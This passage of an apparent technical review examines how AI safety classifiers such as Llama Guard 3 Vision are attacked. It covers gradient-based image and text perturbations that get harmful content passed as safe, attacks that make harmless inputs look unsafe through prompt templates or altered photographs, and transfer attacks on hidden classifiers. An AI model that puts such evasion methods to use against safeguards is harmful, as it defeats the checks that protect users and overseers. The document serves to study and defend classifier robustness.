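Chi and colleagues blame the ambiguity of prompts with images. If a user asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects, the right verdict depends on which object the user means. The response usually makes this clear, so they recommend classifying the response in such cases. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o had an F1 of only 66.7 on responses, but it sometimes refused to classify them, and Meta counted each refusal as "unsafe".

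These figures depend heavily on the test. *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta's model card for the classifier's successor, gives results on another in-house test of responses to prompts with one image. Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of the harmful responses, 10 points more than Llama Guard 3 Vision. Llama Guard 3 Vision therefore caught about 31%, compared with 91.6% on the 2024 test, though neither test involved an attacker. The newer test gives all 13 categories equal weight, which may explain part of the difference.

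### What the attacker knew and could change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In Meta's threat model, the attacker wants the classifier to label a harmful prompt or response "safe" and has full white-box access. For response classification, the attacker also knows the exact harmful response that the classifier will judge, and can use it during the search.

Chi and colleagues left out the opposite attack, which makes a safe conversation look unsafe, because they did not consider it a useful goal. Other researchers later attacked the same model with that goal.

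The team ran two tests, each on 100 harmful conversations. In the image test, they used PGD to change the picture in the prompt, first by at most 8/255 per pixel value, then by at most 128/255, and finally with no effective limit. The classifier rescales each picture into four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels, which hold about 3.8 million colour values, 25 times as many as the 224-by-224 image discussed earlier.

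In the text test, the conversations had no images. The team used GCG to find a string of tokens and appended it to the prompt or, in one version, to the response. The original words stayed in place, so a person could still read the harmful content.

### Results

The last column of this table, calculated from Meta's percentages, gives the share of conversations that the classifier caught before the attack but passed afterwards. It assumes that the classifier still missed every conversation it had missed before the attack, which is reasonable because an attacker has no need to change a conversation that already passes.

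| What the classifier judged | What the attacker changed | Passed as safe before | Passed as safe after | Caught cases that the attack flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Image, up to 8/255 | 21% | 70% | 62% |
| Prompt | Image, up to 128/255 | 21% | 82% | 77% |
| Prompt | Image, no limit | 21% | 82% | 77% |
| Response | Image, up to 8/255 | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| Response | Image, up to 128/255 | 6% | 27% | 22% |
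| Response | Image, no limit | 6% | 27% | 22% |
| Prompt | Text added to the prompt | 4% | 72% | 71% |
| Response | Text added to the prompt | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| Response | Text added to the response | 16% | 75% | 70% |

The image and text tests used different conversations and had different miss rates before the attack, so the last column makes them easier to compare. Changing the prompt flipped 62% to 77% of the caught cases when the classifier judged the prompt, but only 17% to 22% when it judged the response. Adding text to the response itself flipped 70%.

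The results for large image changes are harder to interpret. Suppose a user asks how to build the object in a picture, and the picture shows a bomb. If the attacker replaces the picture with coloured noise, the question is no longer harmful and "safe" is the right verdict, so some of the 82% may not be errors. At 8/255 a person would normally still see the same object, so the rise from 21% to 70% is better evidence of a weakness. The larger limits still matter if the harm is in the text and the attacker adds an image only to fool the classifier, a case that Chi and colleagues also had in mind.

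The text results come from using Llama Guard 3 Vision to classify text alone. Chi and colleagues say the model isn't meant for this and recommend the text-only Llama Guard 3 models instead. The 72% shows that GCG can defeat a classifier of this kind, but it doesn't measure how well the text-only models would resist the attack.

### Why the prompt had little effect on the response verdict

Chi and colleagues conclude that the response classifier relies mainly on the response and largely ignores changes to the prompt. This protects the system because a user can influence the response but can't edit it directly.

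Another possible explanation is that the classifier starts out more certain about harmful responses than about harmful prompts. If the log-odds of "unsafe" were 1.5 for a prompt and 6 for a response, a perturbation that lowered both by 3 would flip only the prompt's verdict, even if the classifier attended equally to every part of the input.

This is probably not the full explanation, because adding text to the response flipped 70% of the caught cases in the same 100 conversations. An attack that changed the right part of the input could therefore reverse most of those verdicts. However, text at the end of the response is closer to the point where the classifier gives its verdict, which may have made the text attack more effective. Chi and colleagues did not test the effect of position separately.

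A more direct way to find out what a response classifier reads is to give it a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* did this with 332 pairs of responses. After its first phase of training, the classifier flagged only the unsafe response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. The paper concluded that the classifier was judging the prompt, which was the same for both responses.

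The developers traced the problem to the training data. Almost 98% of the unsafe responses in it were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well in training by guessing from the prompt. They then trained a copy of the classifier on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, and averaged its weights with the original's.

If a response classifier actually judges the prompt, an attacker could presumably fool it easily by changing the prompt. Other response classifiers therefore may not have the resistance that Meta measured. Meta trained its model on both harmless and harmful responses, which may have taught it to judge the response, but Chi and colleagues don't report a test with matched pairs.

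### What the upper bound covers

Chi and colleagues call their results a "reasonable upper-bound" for the classifier's vulnerability in practice. Their attacker has several advantages that a real one would often lack:

- The attacker knows the response. In a real system, the classifier blocks a flagged response and the user never sees it. An attacker who can run the main model could generate likely responses at home, but a service with a private main model prevents this.
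- The response stays the same when the prompt changes, whereas a real main model might answer differently or refuse.
- The attacker has to fool only one check, and the main model's trained refusals play no part.
- In the last row of the table, the attacker can write in the response. In practice, the attacker would have to make the main model produce the harmful answer and then a string chosen in advance. The string would have to work without knowledge of the answer, or with any answer at all.

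The 75% figure therefore comes from the test least like ordinary use. The 72% figure for altered prompts comes from a test closer to it, because a user can type anything into a prompt and doesn't need to know the response.

The bound covers favourable conditions for the attacker but not every method of attack, so it is not a mathematical bound. The team tried one search method for images and one for text, each with a limited number of steps, and never changed the image and the text together. A better search could only find more errors. The limited search matters more for the text results, since separate GCG runs can end very differently.

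The number of conversations also limits the precision of the results. If the 100 conversations were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for a result of 72% would be

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%. The difference between 22% and 27% amounts to five conversations. The contrast between attacks on prompt verdicts and attacks on response verdicts is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

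But the conversations in the image test may not have been a random sample. The classifier's recall on the full internal test was 62.3%, so it should have missed about 38 of 100 harmful prompts before any attack, but it missed only 21. A random sample would produce 21 or fewer misses less than once in a thousand times. The team may have chosen conversations whose responses were harmful, and their prompts may have been more openly harmful than usual. If so, the margin of 9 points understates the uncertainty about harmful prompts in general.

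### Meta's advice to operators

Chi and colleagues recommend that operators run both prompt and response classification, and their results support this. An altered image would then have to pass both checks. In the image test at 8/255, 22 of the 100 conversations passed the response check, so at most 22 could have passed both, compared with 70 if the operator had checked only the prompt. The real number would probably be lower, because the team searched for a separate image for each check, whereas an attacker would need a single image that passes both. In the text test, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 30, as long as the attacker can change only the prompt.

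A second check also adds false alarms. On Meta's internal test, the false positive rates were 5.2% for prompts and 1.6% for responses, so a system that ran both checks on similar traffic would flag up to 6.8% of harmless exchanges. In some internal tests of Llama Guard 4, Meta found that checking prompts reduced safety violations more than checking responses but led to more refusals. Prompt classification can therefore be more useful than response classification against ordinary users, even if it is easier to fool with a gradient-based attack.

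They also recommend adversarial training, which means adding altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. They suggest that operators of safety-critical applications limit the use of images or add a text-only classifier. Altered pixels can't mislead a text-only classifier, but it also can't detect harm that appears only in the image.

Against GCG, the advice is to filter out improbable text. Such filters use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

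perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the language model gives to each token. The perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000. Strings found by GCG often look like random fragments of words and code, so they tend to have high perplexity, and the filter can reject messages above some threshold. Harmless messages with computer code or rare names can also have high perplexity, so a strict threshold causes more false alarms.

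Chi and colleagues warn that attackers can probably get around these filters with a more sophisticated objective. GCG searches for text that makes the classifier answer "safe", and its objective doesn't favour readable text. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for text that gets past both the filter and the classifier. The team did not test this kind of adaptive attack. They also published no results with any of their recommended measures in place, so the report doesn't show how much each would help.

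Meta describes complete robustness to such attacks as impossible with current methods. It designed the classifier mainly to make AI systems safer in typical, benign use. Against a determined attacker, Meta sees the classifier as one layer on top of the main model's own protections.

### What later developers have tested

Meta's percentages come from testing a 2024 model against attack methods from 2017 and 2023. Llama Guard 4, which has since replaced that model, is built from a different base model, Llama 4 Scout, and has a different vision encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers. Meta reused training data from Llama Guard 3 Vision, so the two may share some weaknesses, but the old results can't be used to estimate how well the new model resists attacks.

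Meta reports no attack test in the model card for Llama Guard 4. The card lists recall, false positive rates and F1 for English, other languages, single images and several images. In it, Meta also warns that the classifier may be susceptible to adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and refers operators to Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate detector for prompt attacks. Llama Guard 4 accepts several images in one prompt, which gives an attacker more pixels to change, but the card has no figures on whether this makes attacks easier.

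OpenAI tested how gpt-oss-safeguard responds to jailbreaks when used as a chatbot. It inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and checked whether the model itself produced unsafe text. The larger version avoided this in at least 98% of cases in every category, and the smaller one in at least 91%. The test didn't measure how often a disguised request would make the model give the wrong verdict under a policy, which is the error that matters in a classifier. OpenAI considers jailbreak resistance less important here because it recommends the models only for internal use. An internal classifier would still process text written by users, even though they would not chat with it directly.

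The main results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and *Shieldstral* come from fixed benchmarks. Some of these include adversarial prompts, but their creators wrote or collected them without using the gradients of the classifier under test. A classifier can learn to recognise known attacks and still fail against a perturbation made for its own weights. For Shieldstral, the most obvious missing test is a gradient-based image attack. It averages an F1 of 83.8 on three image benchmarks, the highest of the classifiers in Mistral's comparison, but this doesn't measure how far its F1 would fall if the images were perturbed by 8/255.

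Astroware AI, the developer of HaloGuard, supplements fixed benchmarks with continuous red teaming, which *HaloGuard 1.0* describes as a source of new adversarial examples for training. For version 2.0, the developers run weekly attacks on a system that uses both the prompt and response classifiers, and they record which classifier should have stopped each successful attack. An earlier version missed some harmful responses that began with a refusal or a long harmless passage. The developers added examples that begin with a refusal to the training data, and they now score both the beginning and the end of long responses.

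This kind of red teaming can find weaknesses that a gradient search would miss, and unlike Meta's experiment, it tests the whole system. But the main results for both versions of HaloGuard don't include a success rate for an attacker who has the weights and uses their gradients.

None of these later reports therefore includes a table like Meta's among its main results. Without one, an operator can't tell whether the newer classifiers are weaker or stronger than Llama Guard 3 Vision on this point, and Meta's model may look worse only because Meta published the numbers. A comparable test would give the share of harmful items the classifier passed before and after the attack, separately for prompts and responses, with a stated limit on the changes. Using 400 randomly chosen conversations instead of 100 would halve the margin of error.

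## Attacks that make safe inputs look unsafe

An attacker can use a classifier's gradients to raise its "unsafe" score as well as to lower it. This lets the attacker change harmless content until the classifier flags it, so that whoever sends that content to the AI system gets a refusal. This is a denial-of-service attack, meaning that it stops legitimate users from using a service. It works by changing the classifier's verdict, whereas many denial-of-service attacks overload a computer. *From Shield to Target* (2026), for example, describes an overload attack that keeps an agent's safety classifier reasoning until it uses up its budget.

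### Who gains from a false alarm

Chi and colleagues dismissed the aim of making safe inputs look unsafe in a footnote to their test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, because it "does not seem to be a useful goal". That is true of the attacker in their test, who writes the prompt and gains nothing when the classifier blocks their own harmless questions. The attack becomes useful when someone else sends the altered content, so the attacker needs a way to get that content into other people's requests.

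Attackers can tamper with a user's input most easily through images. They can post altered photographs on social media and wait for people to download them and ask a chatbot about them. Text is harder to plant because people usually write their own questions. However, some programs wrap each question in a template, which is stored text that the program sends with every request. An attacker could edit the template through a security flaw in the program, or publish a template that people choose to install.

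Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, imagine an AI provider that could gain an advantage by publishing images that its competitors' chatbots refuse to discuss but its own handles normally. They attacked the trained refusals of four open models, not a separate classifier. Changing pixel values by at most 8/255 made one of these models refuse more than 88% of harmless questions about a set of ordinary photographs. Models that the attack had not targeted almost never refused.

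Criminals also sometimes want a false alarm, because it can stop an AI scanner from reading their malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company ESET found malware with a comment meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read the rest of the file. The trick used no gradients and targeted a model's trained refusals.

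Meta's judgement was too broad, because Shao and colleagues had described a use for false alarms four months before Meta's report. But they did not document a company using false alarms against a rival, so the commercial motive remains hypothetical.

### A few words in every request

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested an attacker who has the classifier's weights and can add a short string to the prompt template. They ran the attack on three text-only versions of Llama Guard, using harmless user prompts that included general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and logic puzzles.

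The search starts from an openly harmful request that the classifier already flags. It uses GCG to swap tokens and deletes tokens that matter little. It favours short strings that no longer resemble the original request but still make the classifier answer "unsafe".

Adding strings of about 40 characters to the end of harmless test prompts made Llama Guard 3 flag almost 99% of them as unsafe. Inserting the strings at a random position instead lowered the rate to 84%. The attack worked better on newer versions, with the rate across the study's seven settings averaging 76% for the original Llama Guard, 90% for Llama Guard 2 and 93% for Llama Guard 3.

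One possible reason is that a classifier has to react to a few harmful words in a long text to catch hidden requests, and the attack exploits this. The attack also worked better on short prompts, where the string makes up more of the text.

Some of these flags are defensible even though the user's own question is innocent, because the added strings still contained words associated with harm. When Zhang, Xiong and Mao banned a list of toxic words from strings at the end of the prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 96% to 81% for the original Llama Guard but only slightly, to 98%, for Llama Guard 3, so the banned words explain little of the result for the newer model.

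The attack worked better with the gradient but did not require it. Averaged over three positions in the prompt, its success rate against Llama Guard 3 was 92% with access to the weights and 74% without it. Strings found using Llama Guard 3 also made Llama Guard 2 flag 66% of harmless prompts, but they made OpenAI's GPT-4o refuse fewer than 1%.

An attacker who can edit the template could also paste in an openly harmful sentence or break the program. The search mainly helps hide the attack, because someone who opens the template sees a short piece of nonsense and the refusals seem to be the service's fault.

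### Altered photographs

An attacker who posts a photograph can't choose the words that people will send with it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and the phone maker OPPO, addresses this problem with attacks on four open image classifiers: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard (a relative of LLaVA-Guard, not Alibaba's Qwen3Guard) and ShieldVLM, which reasons before it gives a verdict. The researchers took 100 harmless pictures from each of TextVQA and VQAv2, two public collections of everyday photographs paired with questions.

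The researchers collected pictures that break safety policies and computed their vectors with the classifier's vision encoder. They used PGD to change each harmless photograph, by at most 8/255 or 16/255 per pixel value, so that its vector moved closer to those of the unsafe pictures. PGD also raised the classifier's probability of answering "unsafe" when one of a set of practice questions accompanied the photograph.

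They measured success in three settings:

- With the practice questions, the attacker knows in advance what the user will ask.
- The generic setting has ten questions that suit any picture, such as what it shows. It tests whether the attack carries over to new wording.
- The realistic setting has ten requests that a language model wrote for each picture. For a photograph of a small teal van, one request is to repaint it red and another is to guess the country. This setting is closest to the attack's intended use.

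The researchers compared their method with three existing ones. The method of Shao and colleagues optimises only the verdict on the practice questions. MF-ii-tt makes the photograph resemble a single unsafe picture, as the encoder represents it, and Chain of Attack combines several strategies in repeated steps. The last two methods don't use practice questions, so they have no result in the first setting. These are the shares of harmless TextVQA inputs that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged:

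| Method | Practice questions, 8/255 | Generic questions, 8/255 | Realistic requests, 8/255 | Realistic requests, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shao and colleagues | 95.2% | 56.3% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| MF-ii-tt | – | 40.4% | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Chain of Attack | – | 57.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| New method | 98.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 82.8% |

On VQAv2, the new method reached 80.5% with realistic requests. Doubling the permitted change raised this to 84.3%, and the gain was only about four points on either set.

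The first row contains zeros because the researchers kept only photographs that Llama Guard 3 Vision passed and replaced any question that led to a flag on the unaltered picture. This selection ensures that the attack caused the flags in the other rows. But *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the zeros therefore don't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless requests in ordinary use.

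### Why an unknown prompt weakens the attack

The classifier judges the picture and the words together. Suppose that a harmless photograph with a practice question has log-odds of −4 for "unsafe", and the search alters the pixels to raise this by 5, to 1, so the classifier flags it. A user's question may sound more innocent and start at −6, in which case the same increase leaves it at −1 and the request passes. Or the question may start at −4, but the altered pixels add only 3, again leaving it at −1, because part of their effect depended on the wording of the practice questions.

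A search based only on the classifier's verdict can exploit the wording of the practice questions. The method of Shao and colleagues lost 31 points between the practice questions and the realistic requests, while the new method lost 20. A photograph whose vector resembles those of unsafe pictures apparently looks unsafe to the classifier with most questions. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 75% of the altered TextVQA photographs even without a question. A greater variety of unsafe pictures also made the search more successful, with a success rate of 38% for a single picture and 85% for the largest set.

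New wording doesn't fully explain this, since all four methods did worse on generic questions than on realistic requests, perhaps because asking what a picture shows sounds more innocent than most requests.

The attack also worked on the other classifiers, succeeding in 86% of cases on Qwen-Guard, 79% on LLaVA-Guard and 76% on ShieldVLM with realistic requests on TextVQA at 16/255. ShieldVLM's reasoning therefore gave it little protection, if any. The vision encoder runs before the reasoning starts, so an attack on the vector it produces doesn't need a gradient through the reasoning.

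The researchers could also choose which category of harm the classifier assigned. Using unsafe pictures from one category, they made Llama Guard 3 Vision label about 80% of harmless inputs as violent crime in one test and as sex-related crime in another. If a service suspends accounts over such labels, people could lose access because of an ordinary photograph.

Photographs altered to fool one classifier rarely fooled another, with success rates between 0.7% and 3.7%. The researchers attribute this to differences between the vision encoders. The low transfer would benefit a rival company, because its own classifier would keep working, but it also means an attacker has to know which classifier the target service runs.

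### The cost per 10,000 requests

Take a service that receives 10,000 harmless requests with images and runs Llama Guard 3 Vision on the prompts. At the false positive rate of 5.2% from Meta's own test, it refuses 520 of them without any attack. Now suppose that 100 of the requests contain altered photographs. The service would have refused about five of these anyway. If the attack succeeds on 78.4% of the other 95, it adds about 74 refusals:

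520 + (95 × 0.784) ≈ 594

The total number of refusals rises by only 14%, and the operator might not notice. To double it, the attacker would need altered photographs in about 700 of the 10,000 requests. Scattering pictures around the internet is therefore an inefficient way to disable a whole service. The attacker could do more damage by altering pictures that many customers of one service use, such as the product photographs of a popular shop. Rewording the request would seldom help those customers, because the attack works with most questions.

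The template attack is far more concentrated because it affects only customers whose templates contain one of the attack strings. If a company sent 10,000 text requests through a template with one of the strings for Llama Guard 3, the classifier would flag about 9,880 of them.

### Appeals, human review and a second classifier

Users can appeal a wrong refusal, and a human reviewer can see at once that a picture of a van is harmless. But at 594 refusals per 10,000, a service with a million such requests a day would have 59,400 refusals to review, which would take 990 hours at one minute each. Reviewing only appeals takes less time, but some users will leave instead of appealing, and people whose requests really were harmful can appeal too. Once a reviewer has cleared an altered photograph, the operator can recognise later copies of it, but still needs to check the accompanying text.

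For the template attack, Zhang, Xiong and Mao advise users who see many failed requests to inspect their own setup by hand. The attack adds its string on the user's side, where the operator may not think to look. ESET similarly advises treating a refusal from an AI scanner as a reason for further checks.

The operator can also try to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the picture. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate at 8/255 from 78% to 71%, and smoothing lowered it to 61%. The attack would often still work, then, after websites compress uploaded photographs. Stronger cleaning can make the main model less accurate. When Shao and colleagues added random noise to images, the accuracy of its answers fell from 92% to about 80%.

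A second classifier with a different vision encoder looks more promising. If the service refused a request only when both classifiers flagged it, transfer rates of at most 3.7% would reduce the 74 extra refusals to three or four. But the service would miss more harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 62% of harmful prompts on Meta's test. If the second classifier did equally well and their errors were independent, both would flag only 39%. An attacker would also need to fool only one classifier to get a harmful request through.

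The low transfer rates come from attacks that targeted only the first classifier. Shao and colleagues' method can target several models in one search, so an attacker who knows both classifiers could look for a photograph that both flag.

Altered pixels don't affect a text-only second classifier, but it isn't safe to let that classifier overrule the first one's refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues gave WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 the same 100 harmful requests as text and as pictures of text. WildGuard blocked all 100 as text and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any as pictures. If a system refused requests only when one of these two classifiers agreed, all 100 would get through as pictures.

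Another option is to let the main model answer flagged prompts, and to refuse only if the response classifier flags the answer. In Meta's test, altered images had much less effect on response verdicts than on prompt verdicts, so this might stop most of the false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* attacked only the prompt classifier, so it doesn't show whether this would work. The response classifier would also become the only one that can block a harmful exchange.

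The simplest defense is to raise the classifier's threshold, but this lets more harmful prompts through. Suppose an altered photograph has log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95. To let it pass, the operator could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.96, which corresponds to log-odds of about 3.2. Harmful prompts scoring between 0 and 3.2 would then pass without any attack. An attacker with a harmful prompt at 5 would have to lower its score by less than 2 rather than by 5. An attacker who wants false alarms could also keep altering the photograph until its score exceeded the new threshold.

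Zhang, Xiong and Mao found a similar trade-off when they tested text classifiers with two existing defences, one of which randomly alters the prompt before the classifier checks it. Both defences weakened the attack, but when there was no attack, they reduced recall to below 30% and raised the false positive rate above 10%.

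## Open classifiers as targets, stand-ins and judges in research

Chi and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision to study that model. Researchers also use open classifiers as tools for studying other things. They can use a classifier's gradient to guide a search for failures in the main model. They can also have an open classifier stand in for one they can't download, or use it as the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. In all of these uses, the classifier's own errors affect the results.

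### A random search against Llama Guard

*SelfGrader* describes a prompt classifier that needs no safety training. It asks a general language model to grade a prompt from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and again for harmlessness, and reads both grades from the logits of the numbers. The final score is the average of the maliciousness grade and 100 minus the harmlessness grade. The system blocks the prompt if the score is above 50.

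This method's developers compared it with existing classifiers on 1,000 harmful prompts that people had written to get past chatbots' safeguards. They then ran a random search for text that would move each classifier toward a desired answer when added to the end of a prompt. Such a search makes random changes to the text, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to that answer, and repeats, using the classifier's scores but not its gradients. The desired answer was "safe" for Llama Guard, "0" for SelfGrader, and "No" for SelfDefend, which asks a general model to point out the forbidden part of a prompt.

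| Classifier | Passed, original prompts | Passed, with added text | Passed and drew a harmful reply, original prompts | Passed and drew a harmful reply, with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.2% | 47.1% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| SelfDefend | 26.0% | 29.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| SelfGrader | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two columns are low mainly because the main model, Llama 3 8B, refused most of the prompts by itself. Even without a classifier, it gave harmful replies to only 7.8% of them.

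The added text made Llama Guard catch more prompts. This doesn't make Llama Guard robust, because an attacker would leave the text out, and more than half of the original prompts passed without it. In the same paper, an attack that splits words into unusual tokens raised the average share of harmful prompts that passed Llama Guard from 70% to 90% across six sets of prompts.

The developers suggest that the search failed because each classifier reads the user's prompt inside a much longer text with instructions and policies, which weakens the effect of a few added tokens. The search may also have been too short, but the paper gives the number of steps only for its GCG attack on the main model, not for the random search. It includes no gradient search against the classifiers, so it doesn't show whether gradients would have helped.

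The search was also a weak test of SelfGrader. If the added text made the model answer "0" to both questions, the final score would be

(0 + (100 − 0)) / 2 = 50

This is exactly the threshold, because a low harmlessness grade counts against the prompt. A convincing adaptive attack would have to target the final score instead of a single answer.

### Searching for the main model's failures

Wichers and colleagues used a frozen classifier's gradient to find prompts that draw unsafe responses from the main model. Developers usually pay people to look for such prompts, which is slow. A gradient search can quickly produce many prompts, including wordings that testers would be unlikely to think of.

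The researchers compared 200 prompts from each of several methods and counted the share that were distinct and drew a response that a larger, independent classifier judged unsafe. Of the prompts that people had written for an earlier dataset, 3% met both criteria. The share was 11% for a language model that had learned to write prompts using only the classifier's scores, 33% for the basic gradient search, and 86% for a version of the search that also favoured natural wording. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human testers, who had not written their prompts for this model and could not adjust them after seeing its responses.

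The prompts from the gradient search were also much less readable. When two of the researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5, the basic search averaged 1.7, the natural-wording version 2.3, and the model that learned from scores alone 5.0. Ordinary users would seldom type prompts like those from the gradient search, so it complements manual testing but doesn't replace it.

The failures the search finds can help repair the model. Wichers and colleagues trained the main model to respond safely to 224 of the prompts and then ran the search again. The success rate of the basic search fell from 33% to 2%. For the version in which the classifier saw only the response, it fell from 42% to 11%. Both results come from the same kind of search, so they don't show how the repaired model would respond to human testers or other attacks.

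The search also exposed weaknesses in the classifier. Half of the prompts from the natural-wording version were in German, perhaps because the classifier was trained on little German and sometimes mistook harmless German for unsafe text. When Wichers and colleagues removed German words from the search, the share of responses that the independent classifier judged unsafe on their own rose from 44% to 62%. A developer who runs such a search therefore has to read the results before retraining the main model, or the model may learn to avoid harmless text that the classifier misjudges.

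Google did not publish the LaMDA models used in this experiment. With open classifiers, researchers outside the large companies can run the same kind of test, as long as the main model's weights are open too. The test is easiest if both models share a token vocabulary, as Llama Guard and the Llama model it came from do, because the classifier can then take the main model's blends of tokens directly as input.

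### Stand-ins for hidden classifiers

Researchers who want to test a private classifier can develop a perturbation on an open one and see whether it transfers. In *PRP* (2024), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues found that random search worked about as well as gradients, and that the effects carried over to closed models. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported a success rate of 71% against a system of several safeguards when they could query it, and 33% when they had no access to it.

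McKenzie and colleagues built the system themselves. Its classifiers were few-shot-prompted: a general language model received instructions and a few worked examples in its prompt, with no retraining. They outperformed ShieldGemma across three attacks and two datasets, and reduced the attacks' success rate to 0% on ClearHarm, a dataset of requests related to catastrophic misuse.

The 71% comes from the same dataset and the same kind of classifier as the 0%, so the 0% against existing attacks was weak evidence of how the system would handle an attack designed for it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader example, in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had given attack success rates near zero.

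### The dispute over secrecy

If a company keeps its classifier's weights private, attackers can't get the gradients or run unlimited trials that nobody can log. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that open weights, and to a lesser extent open data and training pipelines, raise the success rate of attacks because attackers can use this knowledge to improve them. It also argues that users probably gain little from openness, because a large model's training data are too large to inspect in depth and its weights don't allow reliable predictions of its behaviour.

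That argument concerns general language models. A classifier is easier to audit because it has a narrow task, and anyone with labelled examples can measure its errors. But much of this auditing needs only the classifier's verdicts, which a hosted service can provide without publishing the weights.

Attackers who can query a hidden classifier can try to estimate its gradient from the scores, but the operator can interfere with this. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) added random noise to a model's output and found that even noise with a variance of one millionth, too small to affect accuracy, could stop such attacks. Suppose that an attacker raises one input number by 0.001 and the true score rises by 0.0005. Noise with this variance has a standard deviation of 0.001, so the difference between two noisy scores is typically off by

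√2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0014

The error is nearly three times as large as the effect the attacker wants to measure. To reduce the error to a tenth of the effect, the attacker would have to repeat the pair of queries about 800 times for each input number, which an operator could notice. But the noise gives no protection against a perturbation that the attacker found on another model. The 2019 paper acknowledges this and concludes that protection against transfer requires changes to how developers train and design models.

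Mangaokar and colleagues doubt that keeping a classifier private offers much protection if effects carry over from public ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe an older argument from computer security against relying on secrecy. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, engineers assume that the attacker knows a system's design and judge the system by the effort needed to break it.

The principle allows one secret, the key, which the owner can replace after a leak. A classifier's weights make a poor key because retraining takes time and the new model may make the same errors. A threshold or a policy text is easier to replace, but an attacker can often learn about both from the system's verdicts.

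Openness can also bring scrutiny. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report on both a benefit and a risk of open weights. They let researchers find and fix flaws in models that most of them could never afford to build, but developers can't recall every copy of a model with a serious flaw. Meta's own white-box test shows that a developer can also measure a classifier's weaknesses before releasing it. A company with a private classifier could publish the same kind of test, but outsiders couldn't repeat it without the weights.

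How much the transfer of attacks between models weakens the protection of keeping a classifier secret depends on the models. The altered photographs in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* rarely fooled a second image classifier. Zhang, Xiong and Mao's strings for Llama Guard 3 often worked on the closely related Llama Guard 2 but hardly ever on GPT-4o.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between general models. They used GCG to find text that made a small Qwen model comply with 99% of the harmful requests they tested. The same text succeeded for 15% of requests on a larger, newer Qwen model that stood in for a closed target, and using more computation hardly raised this figure. In one passage they name a different source model, on which the attack had succeeded only 52% of the time, so the loss in transfer may be smaller than it seems. They tested attacks on trained refusals,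 not on classifiers.

These results suggest that hiding a slightly adapted open classifier protects an operator less than using a classifier with a different origin. But Mangaokar and colleagues' success with closed models shows that a different origin does not guarantee protection.

The two figures from McKenzie and colleagues suggest that limiting queries helps. Attackers without the weights succeeded 71% of the time when they could query the system, and less than half as often when they couldn't. Operators of a public service can't block every query, but they can withhold scores, limit how often each customer may try, and look for long series of similar requests. These measures work only if attackers can't run their own copy of the classifier.

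### How much the gradient adds

Keeping a classifier's weights private protects it less if attackers can do as well without gradients. According to *PDPGD* (2021), a study of attacks on image classifiers, gradient-based attacks should almost always be more precise than others, except where a defence masks its gradients. The evidence for text is less consistent. Zhang, Xiong and Mao's attack on Llama Guard 3 worked better with the weights than without them, while Mangaokar and colleagues found no particular advantage in having them.

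The second result is less surprising given how GCG's computation is divided. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, the gradient takes only about 2% of the computation in the search itself. Nearly all the rest goes to running the model on candidate swaps to see which ones help. A random search skips the gradient but can test just as many swaps, so it falls behind only if the gradient's shortlist is much better than chance. Cardoso and colleagues tested such a shortlist on a small language model and found it an unreliable guide.

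Random search did well in *PRP* but badly against Llama Guard in *SelfGrader*. *PRP* also tested gradient search and found the two methods about equal, while *SelfGrader* tried only random search. The results can both be right if a gradient search with the same aim would also have failed against Llama Guard.

The experiments also had different targets. Mangaokar and colleagues attacked checks on the main model's responses, including checks by general models such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5. SelfGrader's developers attacked Llama Guard, which Meta had trained specifically for classification, as a classifier of prompts. The searches may also have differed in aim and length. To settle the matter, researchers would have to run both searches on the same classifier, with the same aim and amount of computation.

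On this evidence, keeping a classifier secret slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. Secrecy protects best when the classifier has little in common with public ones and the operator limits queries.

### How the judge affects the success rate

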